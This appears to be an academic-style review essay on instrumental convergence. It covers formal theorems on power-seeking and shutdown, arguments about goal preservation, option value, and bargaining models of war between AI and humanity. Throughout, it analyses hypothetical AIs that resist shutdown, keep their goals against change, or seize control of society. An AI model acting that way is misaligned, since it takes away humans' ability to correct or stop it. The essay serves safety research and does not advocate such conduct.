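Proponents of the classical view reply that we shouldn't expect an AI to share Thorstad's scruples, because nobody knows how to make sure it does. Thorstad agrees that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, meaning they will have goals we wouldn't want them to have. But he points out that an AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned too. Catastrophe would require much worse misalignment, and he suggests two forms it could take. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI considers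 some kinds of human disempowerment much less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it cares so much about another goal that an achievable amount of it would outweigh human disempowerment.

Even if an AI cared about us quite a lot, its other goals could swamp that concern. Suppose it considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing a billion theorems. It would refuse to seize power to prove an extra million theorems, but not an extra trillion. Its safety then depends on how many theorems it could prove with everything it might seize, which could be an enormous number. It would be safer if each further theorem mattered less to it, so that no number of them could be worth more to it than a billion are now, or if it refused to trade human freedom for any number of theorems.

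Researchers have two main reasons to expect serious misalignment. The first is that they often have to reward an AI for something easier to measure than what they want. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. The second is that an AI may learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a far more dangerous case, where a superintelligence is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

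Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow with an AI's abilities. He described Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he called far from the best, and asked whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. He argues that modern AIs learn from text covering almost every area of human knowledge, so they understand instructions far better than the agents with the keys and the bucket.

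This is good evidence that a capable AI would know what we meant, but weaker evidence that it would act accordingly. An employer learns little about an applicant's honesty by asking whether they would steal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands human morality perfectly and doesn't care about it. Still, Thorstad is right that a few simple agents with odd habits don't show that misalignment will usually be catastrophic. Similarly, he thinks mathematical theorems on power-seeking provide little evidence about the goals that training would produce.

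### Better than what?

Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. On the most common philosophical account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. But philosophers have struggled to say what baseline this likelihood should be compared with.

Sharadin tests three answers on an academic called Artie. Suppose Artie will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing after applying. Doing nothing then promotes the goal of getting the job, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would. Comparing an act with *not* doing it also fails. Suppose Artie would get the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if not to the head. Writing to the head then guarantees the job but doesn't make it more likely, because Artie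 would have got it anyway by writing to the dean.

The remaining answer is to compare the probability after the act with the probability just before. Suppose Artie's chance of tenure is 95 per cent if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes occasionally and almost zero if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance beforehand is about 91 per cent. Publishing occasionally would then count as a setback, although it is far better than not publishing.

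Sharadin's solution is to name the alternative every time. Doing *a* rather than *b* promotes a goal G if

P(G | *a*) > P(G | *b*).

He illustrates the consequences with a man called Brett. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. But we needn't be afraid of Brett unless those are his only choices.

According to Sharadin, the argument for dangerous AI faces the same difficulty. Almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but few agents will ever have to choose between the two, and we could ensure this by guaranteeing AIs a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources would be dangerous, he argues, but many goals don't provide one. For example, a dollar is as useful as a million for buying a stick of gum.

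The problem illustrated by Arbital's example of the $20,000 flight also affects the stability argument. An AI may have a reason to prefer human society to a nuclear war that would destroy its machines, but no reason to prefer it to a society that the AI controls.

Someone who thinks in terms of expected utility may find this unsurprising, because a maximiser already compares all its options and takes the best. The disagreement is then about which option is usually best. Bostrom's favourite examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of π, where more resources always seem to help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown such goals to be typical of superintelligent agents. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them, and an AI that tried to acquire extreme resources might fail disastrously.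 This is a good reply while the AI is weak, but it loses force as the AI's chance of success rises, as Shulman's comparison of cooperation with attack showed.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. Counting another grain of sand brings the world closer to one where someone has counted every grain, but acquiring a power station does not. On this account, neither peace nor power promotes most goals. But taken alone, the account also implies that buying a plane ticket doesn't promote the goal of reaching San Francisco. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with an account based on probability, which raises the question of alternatives again.

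Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thought it might predict little because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. For instance, we may not be able to say whether an army or a research laboratory would make an agent more powerful without knowing its goals. He thought the claim was more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Options can be hard to rank by stability too. One policy might reduce the risk of war while leaving industry fragile, and another might do the reverse, so two AIs that both wanted stability could disagree about which to choose.

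### An AI that divides up the world differently

Even an AI that pursued power or stability might not seek the kinds we recognise. Wang, in *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025), argues that the usual predictions assume an AI's world model, its internal representation of how the world works, would be much like ours. Without that assumption, it is unclear whether the AI would pursue money, political influence or any other familiar kind of power. Wang doesn't find this reassuring, because such an AI might discover kinds of power that nobody had thought to guard against.

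If Wang is right, it is no safer to predict that an AI would value familiar kinds of stability. Peace, law and public order are categories that people use to understand one another. An AI might represent a city mainly by its electricity use, traffic and data flows. It might then barely notice a coup that left these unchanged, but treat a public holiday, when factories close and traffic changes, as a serious disturbance. It could keep the city extremely stable by its own standards while the inhabitants lost their freedom.

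A useful world model could differ from a human one only so much. A missile that hits a data centre destroys it however the AI classifies missiles, so an AI that plans well has to predict such events somehow. An AI that wants spare parts from a human company also has to understand contracts and prices. Today's large language models, the systems behind most chatbots, learn mostly from human writing, and *Instrumental succession* calls them "already humanized AIs". Wang's argument therefore seems stronger for a future AI that learned mainly from its own sensors and experiments. For AIs trained on human writing, it gives more reason to doubt that they would value peace or order in quite our sense than to doubt that they would notice a war.

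### Would an AI keep its goal?

The stability argument also assumes that the AI, or a successor with the same goal, continues to operate. Bostrom's list of convergent values included protecting the final goal from change, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality.

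In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. She never fails to achieve the goal while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and by Tuesday she no longer has the goal.

The obvious objection is that Ronya set herself up to fail on Monday, while she still had the goal. A critic raised it in the forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, the wall won't get painted. The critic argued that deciding not to press it is irrational, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to getting one. Southan and colleagues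 reply that failing to secure a means is normally irrational, but not when the means is having the goal.

The critic seems right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue whether or not it will still care tomorrow. Another participant expressed the difference in symbols. Let V₀ be the agent's present goal, V*ₜ* the goal it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent might maximise either of these:

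E[Σ V₀(*s*ₜ)] or E[Σ V*ₜ*(*s*ₜ)].

An agent that maximises the expression on the left judges the whole future by its present goal. If that goal is to prove theorems, and the agent could prove 1,000 more by keeping the goal and none after giving it up, it will keep the goal. An agent that maximises the expression on the right judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then. The participant pointed out that such an agent would want to give itself a very easy goal immediately.

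Southan answered that the paper doesn't assume either kind of agent or predict that AIs will change their goals. He accepted that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and denied only that rationality requires keeping it. He also found it plausible that we would build AIs that judge the future by their present goals, since people roughly do that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to preserve those desires.

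An AI whose goal changed could behave better or worse. It might let people correct it, which would remove one of the classical view's reasons for expecting conflict. But an AI that had protected human industry because it needed computers might later adopt a goal that didn't require them.

### What training might reward

All these objections allow that some AIs may pursue useful means because of how people make them. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* discusses an argument that tries to avoid the question of what an AI is like inside by claiming that instrumental convergence "holds for the plans themselves". According to this argument, most plans that would achieve something as ambitious as running a human brain on a computer would be dangerous to carry out, no matter who or what produced them, because so many involve seizing resources and removing obstacles. The post replies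 that an AI doesn't pick a plan at random, and that how it makes decisions affects which plans it considers and rejects.

Training could shape those decisions. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and each step carries a 1 per cent chance that a crash, a lost file or an expired password will make the whole task fail. An AI that takes no precautions will finish about 13 per cent of the time. If backups and spare passwords cut the risk to 0.1 per cent a step, it will finish about 82 per cent of the time. A developer who rewards finished tasks will reward the careful AI about six times as often, even without intending to teach it caution. With a ten-step task the figures are about 90 and 99 per cent, so training favours caution much less. This is a good reason to expect AIs trained on long tasks to make a habit of pursuing useful means. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control*, a guide from a careers organisation,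 warns that AIs given bigger and harder tasks may develop dangerous long-term goals and seek power.

Training rewards only the means that help during training. An AI that spends weeks writing software may learn to guard its files and its access to computers, but it won't be rewarded for preventing a war, since wars rarely interrupt its tasks. It could also learn to seize other people's computers if that helped and nobody noticed, but developers who noticed would penalise it. Training on long tasks is therefore a more direct reason to expect AIs to protect their own work than to expect them to take over or keep the peace. A capable AI might extend this habit of protecting things to the power grid or international politics, but that would depend on what it had learned to care about and how far ahead it planned.

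People may also hand over these tasks deliberately. *Instrumental succession* argues that current language models have no fixed final goals and mostly serve the passing goals of their users. Their human controllers protect them, buy them more computers and maintain their supporting systems. The paper predicts that people will gradually delegate more of this work to AIs. An AI might then guard power stations and supply chains because its operators had told it to, long before it had any final goal for which they were useful.

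## Whether decision theory predicts a preference for certainty and open options

The sceptics' main objection is that we can't predict what an AI will do unless we know what it wants. Several researchers have tried to work out how much we could predict without knowing this, by proving theorems about every possible goal or about goals picked at random. Most of these theorems concern power and shutdown rather than peace or the environment, but they bear on the stability argument because an agent that wanted to keep its options open would have a reason not to destroy what it couldn't replace, and an agent that preferred predictable results would have a reason to prevent upheavals.

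### Reordering the rewards

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that learns from rewards. The model has a finite set of states, such as the positions in a video game, and a set of actions that move the agent between states, sometimes with some randomness. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total reward, with later rewards counting for less at a rate set by a number γ between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the next one.

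Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(*s*) be the total discounted reward that an agent starting in state *s* can collect by following an optimal policy for R. The power of that state is then

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)],

where E is an average over many reward functions. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state for ever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

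There are infinitely many reward functions, so it isn't obvious what "most of them" means. Turner and colleagues start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. They say that most reward functions favour one act over another if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many reassignments favour the first act as favour the second.

For example, suppose an agent can either enter a tunnel that leads only to end state A, or walk to a crossroads and choose between end states B and C. It cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The reward of 3 is at A in two of the six possible orders and at B or C in the other four, so walking to the crossroads is best in two thirds of cases. The same is true of any three distinct rewards, because only the position of the highest one matters.

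The proof of the general result works by swapping rewards. If a reward function favours the tunnel, exchanging the rewards of A and B moves the highest reward to B, so the new function favours the crossroads. Each function that favours the tunnel is therefore matched by a different one that favours the crossroads, which means at least as many functions favour the crossroads as the tunnel. The argument works whenever the futures that follow one act include a relabelled copy of all the futures that follow the other. Turner and colleagues admit that real environments seldom have such exact symmetry, but they prove a more widely applicable version for agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future.

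Resistance to shutdown follows from this version if the agent can never leave the shutdown state. Suppose an agent could end up switched off or in any of nine other permanent states. Shutdown has the highest reward in one tenth of the reorderings, so the agent would avoid it in the other nine tenths. Turner and colleagues give the example of a Pac-Man player who will be killed by a ghost if they go left, but can reach thousands of different long-run futures if they go another way. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's usual score.

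The action that most reward functions favour sometimes gives an agent less power than an alternative. In one small example from the paper, an agent can go straight to a junction that leads to two end states, or go first to an intermediate place where it can either stay or continue to the junction. The intermediate place has a power of 3/4 because it leaves three possible end states, while the junction has a power of 2/3. But going straight to the junction is optimal two thirds of the time, because the other route is a detour unless the agent wants to stay at the intermediate place.

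The example closest to the stability argument is a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one, so breaking it now closes off options and opens no new ones. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies would therefore tend to avoid breaking it. The same reasoning could apply to a coral reef or a parliament. If an AI didn't yet know whether it would have a use for either, it would do well to leave both intact, provided that waiting did it no harm.

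Unlike a vase, which can't do anything to the robot, a parliament might vote to switch an AI off, so leaving the parliament alone could close off the AI's options as well as keep them open. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers other agents. They caution that their theorems assume an agent that finds the best policy and always knows what state it is in, and so don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to policies that agents learn.

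### What the counting leaves out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad accepts the mathematics but raises three objections to using it as evidence of catastrophic risk. One, which he calls *premise shifting*, is that critics doubt an AI would want to disempower humanity, while the theorems concern whether it would resist being switched off. In the theorems, "power" also means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an AI that wanted only to save the whales would seek it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that nation-states seek power without destroying all their competitors.

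Someone worried about AI could reply that resistance to shutdown matters even if it isn't a plan to take over, because people would want to be able to stop an AI that was doing serious damage for some other reason. This is a good reply, but it makes the theorems one part of a longer argument. The stability argument has a similar gap, since an AI that doesn't break things needlessly may still have a reason to break them.

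Thorstad's *Dreamland problem* concerns how the model counts states. Suppose an AI's designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep. It can move freely among them but never leave. If Dreamland has 91 end states and the rest of the world has nine, the highest reward will be in Dreamland in 91 per cent of reorderings. The AI should then try to enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that implied it would avoid shutdown. If it would, designers can easily fix the danger this way. But it might not, because counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, and in that case the number of states was never a good guide to what the AI would do.

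Defenders can answer that we should count only differences that an agent might plausibly care about. That seems right, but it means assuming something about the agent's goals, which the theorems were supposed to make unnecessary. Defenders have a better answer if the AI could enter Dreamland at any time. A patient AI that stayed awake for now would keep all its other options and could still enter Dreamland later, however many states Dreamland contained. The same reasoning applies to the vase. A broken vase could lie on the floor in millions of arrangements, but a robot that leaves the vase intact can still bring about any of them later.

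A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley doesn't rely on counting states. As Thorstad explains, it concerns an agent that can affect whether someone presses its shutdown button. Under six assumptions, the agent will prevent the press if it prefers what would happen without it, and will cause the press if it prefers what would happen after it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, who would prefer to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. We can't predict this from the dog's tastes in food alone, because a request changes what he wants to do. Thornley's theorem is therefore compatible with an AI that prefers to go on working but also prefers not to interfere once someone has asked it to stop.

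Thorstad's remaining objection is that reorderings are *motivationally inert*, meaning that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would make most reorderings favour a crime. But this doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming a criminal. Similarly, if an AI accepts shutdown but most reorderings of its values would make it resist, we can't infer from this that it could easily have turned out otherwise.

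Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer a partial answer by taking training into account. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that it learns one of them. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to carry on in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. This is an improvement because the rewards rule out some goals. But many goals may fit the same rewards, and the result depends on how likely training is to produce each of them. Someone who has never had a chance to rob a bank doesn't decide at random when they get one. If training tends to teach an AI general habits, such as doing what people ask, we can't predict its behaviour in new situations by counting how many of the goals that fit its rewards favour each action.

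### Desires picked at random

Gallow sets aside the question of how training shapes an AI. He grants for the sake of argument that we should think of a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what we could then predict. A desire function D gives a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds the agent likes more. Gallow makes three assumptions about these numbers:

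- we expect the same number, on average, for every world;
- each number is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount;
- learning how much the agent likes one world doesn't help us guess how much it likes another.

He proves that in any one-off choice, the agent is then as likely to prefer act *a* to act *b* as to prefer *b* to *a*. So if an AI had to choose only between preserving society and overthrowing it, we would have to consider the two choices equally likely. When there are several acts to choose from, none can have more than an even chance of being the best, since it would have to beat each of the others.

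With three or more acts, however, some are more likely to be best than others. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. If the agent's liking for each world follows the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ, then its expected utility for an act has standard deviation

σ × √(Σ P(W)²),

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. An act with one certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ. With two equally likely outcomes the figure falls to about 0.71σ, and with four it falls to 0.5σ. Averaging makes an act less likely to be extremely good or extremely bad, because a wonderful outcome will often share the average with a mediocre one. An act with uncertain results is therefore less likely to be the agent's favourite, and also less likely to be the one it likes least.

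The effect is small. If one act has a certain outcome and two others have two equally likely outcomes each, the agent has about a 37 per cent chance of choosing the certain act and a 32 per cent chance of choosing each of the others. Even if the other two acts had a thousand equally likely outcomes each, its chance of choosing the certain act would be only about 49 per cent. Gallow compares this bias to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

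The other two biases appear when an agent makes several choices in a row. One is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent will choose between *a* and *b* tomorrow, but could change its desires today in a way that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever it prefers. Even if it also cares whether its desires change, the value of changing them is one random number, while the value of keeping them is the larger of two. If all three numbers come from the same distribution, it has a two-thirds chance of keeping its desires. In a forum reply, Gallow explained that this is only a bias against changing desires. It doesn't extend to dying, which ends an agent's desires without changing them.

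The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. If the agent knows there are ten prizes and values each at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that it prefers a later prize to the first and so waits.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology, resources or cognitive enhancement. He uses Russian roulette to show how survival differs from keeping options open. An agent can end the game safely or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent biased towards acts that allow more choices would tend to play, although its chance of surviving ten rounds is about 16 per cent. Gallow adds that if an AI is very disruptive, ending its own life may leave less to chance than protecting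 it.

Gallow's result seems to contradict the finding that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because the two models treat death differently. In the shutdown model, being switched off is a single state with a single reward. Gallow's agent can care about what happens to the world after it dies, and he pointed out in the forum discussion that its goals might be achieved without it. It can also want death as an end in itself, as some people do.

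Gallow's model probably doesn't describe most AIs that people would build, because it assumes that how much an AI likes one world doesn't help us guess how much it likes another. An AI that wants paperclips violates this assumption, since it gives the same value to a huge number of worlds that have equally many paperclips but differ in every other respect. For an AI whose desires have a pattern like this, factories and electricity may help in almost every situation it expects to face. The chess robot's reason to guard its plug also depends on this kind of pattern. A paperclip-maker may therefore still have an interest in survival, but Gallow's theorems show that we can't derive that interest from rationality alone.

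### Would removing people keep options open?

Gallow doubts that an AI biased towards certainty and open options would have a reason to get rid of people, who are unpredictable and could switch it off. A world without people might be easier to predict, but an AI deciding whether to attack has to consider everything that could happen along the way. How people would respond to an attempt to exterminate them is very uncertain, so the attempt may leave more to chance than living alongside them.

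Removing people might also close off options. Other agents force an AI to make decisions by making offers, asking questions and causing problems, so an AI alone on a planet of machines might have fewer choices to make. Human extinction would also be irreversible, like breaking the vase. This gives the stability argument some support, but a bias towards having more decisions to make isn't obviously a bias towards peace, since a civil war also forces many decisions on everyone involved.

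### When we can rank options by power

In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes). If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an expected-utility maximiser will never do worse there, so an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries include a better one for every agent that isn't indifferent among all outcomes, every such agent will choose that position and may give something up or take a risk to reach it.

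Tarsney's analysis gives stronger support for a preference for survival than Gallow's does. A dead agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. A living agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options too. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealisation. It assumes that the agent doesn't care about being alive for its own sake, whereas Gallow's agent may.

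Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such options would predict the choices of all agents with random goals. To see why, suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can have only one of two devices. A shield lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A lever lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one quarter and leaves each of the others at one twelfth.

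| Agent | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that likes almost every outcome takes the shield, which protects it against the few disasters, while one that dislikes almost every outcome takes the lever, which makes its favourite more likely. We can't say which device gives more power until we know which kind of agent is choosing.

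The stability argument applies to an AI that is easily satisfied. If an AI would be content with most futures in which its machines kept running, it would care mainly about avoiding war, collapse and other disasters. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would want to control the future itself, because most peaceful futures would produce few paperclips and so be nearly worthless to it.

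These difficulties mostly disappear when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. With that power, it could get almost anything the shield or the lever would give it, and almost anything else it preferred. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would find that chance tempting, though Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already have very good prospects and for those that would lose a lot by seeking power. In a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't come close to controlling everything, he thinks we may learn little about what an AI would do from the general usefulness of power.

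An AI could have near-absolute power while people still have power too. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings, but who would each go along with whatever anyone else suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another, and people and a misaligned AI probably wouldn't defer to each other.

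### The value of waiting before an irreversible loss

Keeping options open is most useful to an agent that expects to learn something before it has to choose. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in a 1974 analysis of irreversible environmental damage. They argued that when people are uncertain about a natural area's future benefits, and will know more later, they should be more reluctant to develop it than a simple comparison of expected benefits would suggest.

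Suppose a landowner can convert a forest into farmland now for a benefit of 10. If the landowner keeps the forest, it will turn out to be worth either 16 or 0, with equal chances. The landowner will find out which before deciding again, and can still convert it then for a benefit of 9.

- Converting the forest now is worth 10.
- Preserving it for good is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0, or 8.
- Waiting is worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 9, or 12.5, because the landowner will keep the forest if it proves valuable and convert it if it doesn't.

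A landowner who compared only the first two figures would cut the forest down and lose an expected benefit of 2.5.

Waiting loses its advantage if the landowner will learn nothing in the meantime. The later choice would then be between a forest with an expected worth of 8 and a conversion worth 9, so waiting would be worth only 9 and converting now would be better. If the landowner had some chance of learning the forest's worth, waiting would be better as long as that chance was above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

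A similar principle holds for information in general. Tarsney cites a 1966 theorem by the mathematician I. J. Good that free information never lowers a maximiser's expected utility, because the maximiser can always ignore it and act as it would have anyway. An AI that might discover a use for an unstudied species, or for people, therefore has a reason to put off destroying them. Option value is a better basis for caution than the number of later choices, because it depends on what those choices might be worth. But it shrinks as the AI learns, until the AI is like the landowner with nothing to find out.

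Waiting is also worthwhile only if the landowner will still be able to act later. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else will take the forest first and leave the landowner with nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 12.5, or 8.75, so converting now is better. But if a fence costing 1 would remove the danger, fencing the forest and waiting would be worth 11.5, more than either alternative. An AI that feared people would interfere with its plans could reason in the same way. It would have a reason to keep society intact for now and to make sure that society couldn't act against it.

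### Leaving less to chance by preserving society or by controlling it

Gallow's bias towards certainty could favour either preserving society or controlling it, depending on how likely an attempt to take control is to succeed. Suppose an AI sees five equally likely futures if it leaves society alone. If it tries to take over, success leads to one particular future, and failure leads to one of ten equally likely bad outcomes. We can measure how little each course leaves to chance by adding the squares of the probabilities of its possible outcomes, as in Gallow's formula.

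Leaving society alone scores 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. An attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success scores about 0.10, so preserving society leaves less to chance. An attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success scores about 0.64. The two scores are equal when the chance of success is about 41 per cent.

This bias would still be a weak reason to expect the AI to choose either course. Suppose it could also move to another planet, with five equally likely results. If its desires were random in Gallow's sense, increasing its chance of a successful takeover from 20 to 80 per cent would raise the probability that it preferred takeover from about 31 to about 39 per cent. Its desires would affect its preference far more than the predictability of the results would.

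Defenders of the stability argument can reasonably say that the bias favours preserving society while an AI is weak, because a failed coup could have almost any outcome. But free people keep inventing things, electing governments and building new AIs, so an AI that only preserved society would always face surprises. An AI confident of taking control could make the future much more predictable by deciding which of those things to allow.

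## When a rational agent prefers peace to conflict

An attempt to take control may start a war, and wars destroy things that both sides want. An AI that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would both be worse off if their data centres were bombed, so avoiding conflict seems a good candidate for a convergent instrumental goal. Similar reasoning applies to states, and political scientists have long puzzled over why sensible leaders ever choose war if it is so wasteful.

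### Dividing a hundred units

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that a good explanation of war has to show what stops the two sides from finding a settlement that both prefer, and that most explanations don't. Showing that a government expects to gain by fighting isn't enough, since its opponent may prefer giving up part of what is in dispute to suffering the damage of a war and perhaps losing everything.

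In his model, two sides dispute something worth 1 in total. Side A would win a war with probability *p* and take everything. War would cost A an amount *c* and B an amount *d*, whoever won. A can therefore expect *p* − *c* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *d*. If *x* is A's share in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war whenever

*p* − *c* < *x* < *p* + *d*.

As long as fighting costs anything, some settlement meets this condition.

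Suppose an AI and humanity have 100 units of resources to divide. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting. War is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units to the AI and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 units to humanity. Both do better than war under any split that gives the AI between 60 and 80 units.

If a war would kill the engineers who run the AI's power stations, raising the AI's cost of fighting from 10 units to 50, the AI would accept any share above 20. Fearon's model therefore makes precise the idea that a dependent AI has more reason to compromise.

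However, an AI could have reason to avoid war and still offer people intolerable terms. Suppose it became so strong that it would win 99 per cent of the time and lose only 1 unit in the fighting. It would insist on at least 98 units. People would expect to lose 9 units by fighting, so even accepting nothing would be better for them. Peace would still be better for both sides, but people would keep at most 2 units in 100.

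The result also assumes that neither side likes to gamble, so that each would rather have half of what is in dispute than an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thought few leaders had wanted such gambles, with Hitler a possible exception. Some AIs might want them because of their final goals. An AI that needed 90 units to build one machine, and had no use for a smaller share, would prefer a 70 per cent chance of everything to any settlement that people would accept. Avoiding war therefore serves a wide range of goals, but not goals that require an overwhelming share.

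### Why the two sides might miss a deal

The sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of victory at 90 per cent while people put their own at 50 per cent. The AI then insists on 80 units and people insist on 40, which together is more than there is to share. Fearon pointed out that they could in principle compare their information and correct the mistake, so something must keep them from sharing it honestly. One obstacle is that a side may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

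Even a side that understands this may do best to risk a war. Suppose people don't know whether they face a strong AI, which would win 70 per cent of the time and settle for 60 units, or a weak one, which would win 40 per cent of the time and settle for 30. Offering 60 keeps the peace either way and leaves people with 40. Offering 30 leaves them with 70 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth only 20 to them if the AI is strong. The low offer is better if they think the AI is more than 40 per cent likely to be weak. A strong AI can't prevent the war just by announcing its strength, because a weak one would say the same.

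In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He thinks the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about their relative strength. Generals can study earlier wars and estimate what an enemy has spent on weapons, but nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There has never been a war between AIs and people to learn from, and biological weapons might not affect machines. Many people might also assume that AIs would always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. He recommends war games, research into how AIs work internally, and better measurement of the abilities that matter in war.

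Some things are also hard to divide. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon doubted that many disputes are impossible to divide, because one side can usually pay the other or give way on something else. The sides can also draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. In the running example, a lottery that gave the AI a 70 per cent chance of getting everything would be worth 70 units to the AI and 30 to people, 10 more for each than a war with the same odds.

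But if people lost the draw, they would have nothing and could still expect 20 units from fighting. The lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves in advance to accept the result. For this reason, the political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to solve such problems among themselves by inspecting one another's minds or building an AI that both sides trust. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which is mainly about conflict between AIs, adds that copies of the negotiators could do the inspecting and report only what each side needed to know. An AI could then prove its strength without revealing a weakness that its rival might exploit.

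Clifton gives several reasons why AIs might still fight. Building an AI that both sides trusted could take so long that a rival pulled ahead. AIs might learn to start destructive wars before they learned to build a trusted AI. Some AIs might be so complex that others could find out how willing they were to fight only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power. People would have a further difficulty because they can't copy themselves for an AI to inspect.

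Binding promises can also cause a war. Suppose each side commits to a demand without knowing what the other will demand. The AI can ask for 65 or 75 units and people for 25 or 35, and they split anything left over equally. If both make the larger demand, their demands total 110 units, which is more than there is to divide, and they must fight. Each does better with the larger demand if it thinks the other will probably make the smaller one, so two optimistic sides could go to war even though each demand was acceptable on its own. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to a further round of bargaining if their commitments clash. He also warns that an agent whose threats are more believable may make more of them.

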